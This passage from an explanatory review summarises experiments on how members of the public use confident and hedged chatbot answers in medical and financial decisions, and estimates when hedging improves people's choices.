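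None of these studies has shown less harm to real users. Zong, Damani and Senoglu and their colleagues, as well as OpenAI, counted wrong answers on questions with known solutions, while Gringras scored the text of replies to invented patients. Fewer wrong answers should mean less harm if people would have acted on those answers and can get better advice elsewhere when the model declines, but these experiments measured neither condition.

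## Trials of how people use confident and hedged advice

The training and prompting experiments had no real users, but other researchers have given members of the public chatbot answers and recorded their decisions. Most of these trials used invented cases or exam-style questions, so they did not measure whether those decisions caused harm.

### Where the conversation fails

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot from OpenAI, Meta or Cohere. The control group used any source they liked, such as a web search or their own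 judgement. Participants had to decide what might be wrong and what to do, as though they had the symptoms at home.

On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital, in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified relevant conditions in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

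On their own, the models could nearly always name a relevant condition, so most of people's failures to identify one arose in their conversations with the models. But the models were also often wrong about what to do, so about 44% of people's decisions would still have been wrong if they had passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly.

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, from the University of Oxford, describes three problems with the conversations. People often didn't know which facts the chatbot needed. The chatbots' answers varied widely with small changes in wording, such as whether someone said a headache had developed "suddenly". Replies mixed good and bad recommendations, and people struggled to tell them apart.

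Expressing doubt could help with the mixed replies, because a model could mark the suggestions it was least sure of. It would help less when people leave out facts, such as the blood thinner they didn't mention when asking about ibuprofen. A severe headache that starts suddenly can mean bleeding on the brain, but if the man never mentions how his started, the model could reasonably be confident that the cause is minor.

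Bean and colleagues also found that neither multiple-choice benchmarks nor conversations with simulated users could have predicted these failures. The trial is limited because its participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might notice and report things that a written scenario leaves out. The chatbots also date from 2024, and a newer model might ask more questions.

### How people judge an ordinary answer

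Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied how certain the models sounded, which Bean and colleagues did not do. In their experiments, 301 Americans read questions and a model's answers with explanations, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw the model's internal confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

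People who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates was about 0.59 to 0.60 for the three models, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not clearly better at judging the answers.

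People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions that gave a wide spread of model confidence, which left GPT-3.5 with an accuracy of only 55% and PaLM 2 with 50%. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions affects the overestimate more than the AUROC.

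Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without making them better at spotting errors. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Across the three models, the AUROC of people's estimates was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase. Three paragraphs of background from a chatbot may therefore make a drug dose more believable without helping the reader check it.

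*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) also tested trust in medical answers, including some that doctors had rated poorly. A language model answered 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public. Four physicians rated the model's answers, and 44% fell into the low-accuracy group. In a series of experiments, 300 people without medical expertise then judged a selection of answers from the doctors and the model.

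When asked whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer, people were right about half the time, and they were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the low-accuracy ones. They also found the model's answers easier to understand. The Swiss patient with double vision had also found ChatGPT clearer than his doctors.

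The "low accuracy" group included any answer that most of the physicians rated "maybe" or worse, so not all of it was plainly wrong advice. People also said what they would do without having to do it. Shekar and colleagues did not vary how certain the answers sounded, so their results show that people trust poor answers, but not that a confident tone is the reason.

One of their examples shows how a hedge can mislead. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is to drain the air from around a collapsed lung. The model replied that the surgery might help but "this is not guaranteed". This cautious wording leaves the patient considering an operation the doctor had ruled out.

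### What a hedge changes

Wording can have a large effect on trust. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares the share of people who relied on an answer when it was introduced with different phrases. The share was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". All the published shares are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" may therefore be partly chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "completely sure" is far too large to be explained that way.

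Steyvers and colleagues also found that people trusted answers less when the wording expressed uncertainty. They had assigned low-, medium- and high-confidence wording to answers without regard to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, they kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match. In that subset, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, because no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

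However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they disagreed, they were right on 33% of the questions and the model was right on 39%.

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they wanted. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These were lightly edited answers that Microsoft's Copilot had given in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. Another saw first-person hedges on half the answers, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the third saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges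 at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

| | No AI answers | AI, no hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | AI, first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Right answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Reported doing their own web search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 23.2% | 27.0% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and raised their accuracy by about nine percentage points. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance. People who saw first-person hedges more often attributed the doubt to the system's limitations, while people who saw impersonal hedges more often thought the question was hard or the sources conflicted.

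The last row of the table shows that having an AI answer at all affected how many people searched the web more than either kind of hedge did. Nearly everyone searched when they had no AI answer, but fewer than one in five did when they had an unhedged one. Hedges reversed only a little of this drop. Within the first-person group, 34% reported searching when the answer was hedged and 23% when it was not, so about two-thirds accepted or rejected even a hedged answer without searching.

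People who saw no AI answers did best, but that result depends on the AI being wrong half the time. When the AI was right, people who saw its unhedged answers were right 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for those who saw no AI answers. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 33.0% and 64.7%. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, its unhedged answers would start to help once it was right about 75% of the time.

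First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges). This gives some support to the commercial worry that cautious assistants will lose users, although people who say they would rather not use a system may still keep using it.

### Confidence shown as numbers and colours

A developer could show how confident a model is without changing the wording of its answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three such displays with 192 American graduates who had no medical jobs. As in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants answered eight medical questions with an AI that was wrong on four, and they could follow links or search the web. One display gave a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer. Another split the answer into reasoning steps and gave a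 figure for each. The third shaded words in red, using deeper shades for less probable words.

| | No display | One figure | Figure for each step | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Right answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. One possible reason is that most words in a fluent answer have a high probability even when the claim is false, so most of the text has no warning colour. A low probability can also just mean that the model had several equally good ways to phrase something.

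People who saw a figure for each step checked less. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They searched more often when the AI was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%), so some of the checking they skipped was unnecessary, but their accuracy did not improve.

The uncertainty figures came from GPT-4o mini. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not choose answers for the accuracy of their figures, because they wanted to reproduce the output of current methods, which often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Their trial is therefore evidence against displaying such figures, but it doesn't show how people would respond to accurate ones. Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate, but none of these trials used a model trained this way.

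### Trust in financial chatbots

SlashGear's *Why You Should Think Twice About Asking ChatGPT For Financial Advice* describes a study in which people trusted overconfident financial chatbots more than balanced ones. The article attributes the study to the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and gives no title, but its description closely matches *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, a 2025 conference paper by Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues. If this is the same study, the article simplifies it, because the researchers varied the chatbot's personality, not its confidence.

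Each participant played an investor based on a short description, such as someone who wanted stable returns and regular dividends. A chatbot built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four companies' shares. The participant ranked the four, and the researchers compared this ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores, using a correlation where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. In the personality part of the study, 31 people each tried an "extroverted" chatbot and a "conscientious" one.

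The extroverted chatbot used more positive words, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. Seven of the 31 participants described the extroverted chatbot as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident. Takayanagi and colleagues read the conversations and found that the extroverted chatbot tended to overlook serious drawbacks, so the two differed in what they told people as well as in how sure they sounded.

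People were more willing to use the extroverted chatbot again (5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.9). They reported clearly more emotional trust in it only when both chatbots had understood their preferences, and their trust in the two chatbots' competence did not differ. Their rankings of the four shares were closer to the expert's when they used the conscientious chatbot (a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.12). With so few shares and about 30 people, a gap that size could easily arise by chance, and Takayanagi and colleagues report no test of it. So the evidence that people preferred the worse adviser is weaker than the news account suggests.

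Another part of the study gives better evidence that people cannot recognise bad financial advice. It compared a chatbot that used the investor's preferences with one that did not. When the personalised chatbot had identified the preferences correctly, participants' rankings correlated with the expert's at 0.48. When it had got them wrong, the correlation was −0.23, so its advice tended to steer people towards the wrong shares. Yet participants rated the two chatbots almost equally on six of seven measures, including trust.

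*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which people chose between two virtual index funds. One fund was strictly better, which avoided the problem of deciding which investment was best. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), 3,700 people took part. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Paid human advisers had less influence than the chatbots.

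### Warnings on every answer

Greubel and colleagues also told some participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice. The chatbot influenced these participants just as strongly, even though they had a general reason to distrust its advice. A warning about the chatbot's accuracy, rather than its motives, might work differently.

Chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers anyway. Without the notices, people might accept even more wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues also cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about the limits of language models reduced excessive trust.

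The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that hedging some answers can make people more careful about the others too. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group still answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. This analysis was exploratory and had wide margins of error. A general warning could plausibly make people more careful in the same way.

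How people explain a warning may also matter. Of the 186 people who saw hedges in that experiment, 102 thought the system could not answer the question properly. A few thought the hedges were there to avoid liability or to follow a rule about medical questions. A warning on every reply makes the last two explanations more plausible, since the system cannot be unusually unsure about everything.

### Does a hedge have to mark the wrong answers?

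Hedging can help people avoid a model's wrong answers, but it can also cause mistakes by making them doubt right ones. Physicians in the randomised study by Wu and colleagues often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, so even professionals can lose useful advice. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, however, accuracy rose even though the hedges fell on right and wrong answers alike. The exploratory analysis helps explain why.

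| Share of people who answered correctly | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge cost 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and gained 8.4 when it was wrong. Half the AI's answers were wrong, so the gains outweighed the losses. Most chatbots are right more often than that. If $H_w$ is the number of wrong answers with a hedge and $H_r$ the number of right answers with one, the change in the number of correct decisions is

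$$\Delta = 0.084\,H_w - 0.030\,H_r$$

Hedging every answer would have a net benefit only if more than about 26% of a system's answers were wrong. For impersonal hedges, which lost 11.7 points on right answers and gained 15.2 on wrong ones, the threshold is about 43%.

The next table applies these effects to GPT-4o's answers to the American medical licensing questions. About 11% of those answers were wrong. The cut-offs for stated confidence and token probability are the ones Bentegeac and colleagues found, but here the low-scoring answers are hedged instead of withheld.

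| Per 1,000 answers, GPT-4o hedges ... | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Change in correct decisions, first-person | Change in correct decisions, impersonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every answer | 110 | 890 | −17 | −87 |
| those with low stated confidence | 80 | 300 | −2 | −23 |
| those with low token probability | 95 | 185 | +2 | −7 |
| only the wrong ones | 110 | 0 | +9 | +17 |

These are rough estimates that combine two studies with different questions, and they leave out any general increase in caution. The hedges' effects are also uncertain by several points, so results close to zero could be positive or negative. The finding that hedges help more when a model has better discrimination is more reliable. Even perfectly placed hedges would correct only 9 to 17 of the 110 mistakes, because many people accept a wrong answer despite the hedge and others already reject it without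 one.

The calculation also assumes that rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one. That was true in the experiment, because anyone who rejected a "yes" had to answer "no". But someone who doubts a chatbot's drug dose can ask a pharmacist before taking the drug. With the values used earlier for a drug dose (a benefit of 1, a harm of 9, and 0 for rejecting the advice), first-person hedges on all 1,000 answers would lead about 9 people to avoid a harmful mistake, a gain of 83 units, and about 27 to miss out on good advice, a loss of 27.

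On those assumptions, even indiscriminate hedging would be worthwhile if people kept reacting to it. Participants in the experiment saw only eight answers, four of which had no hedge. Someone who has read the same hedge on every reply for a month may no longer notice it.
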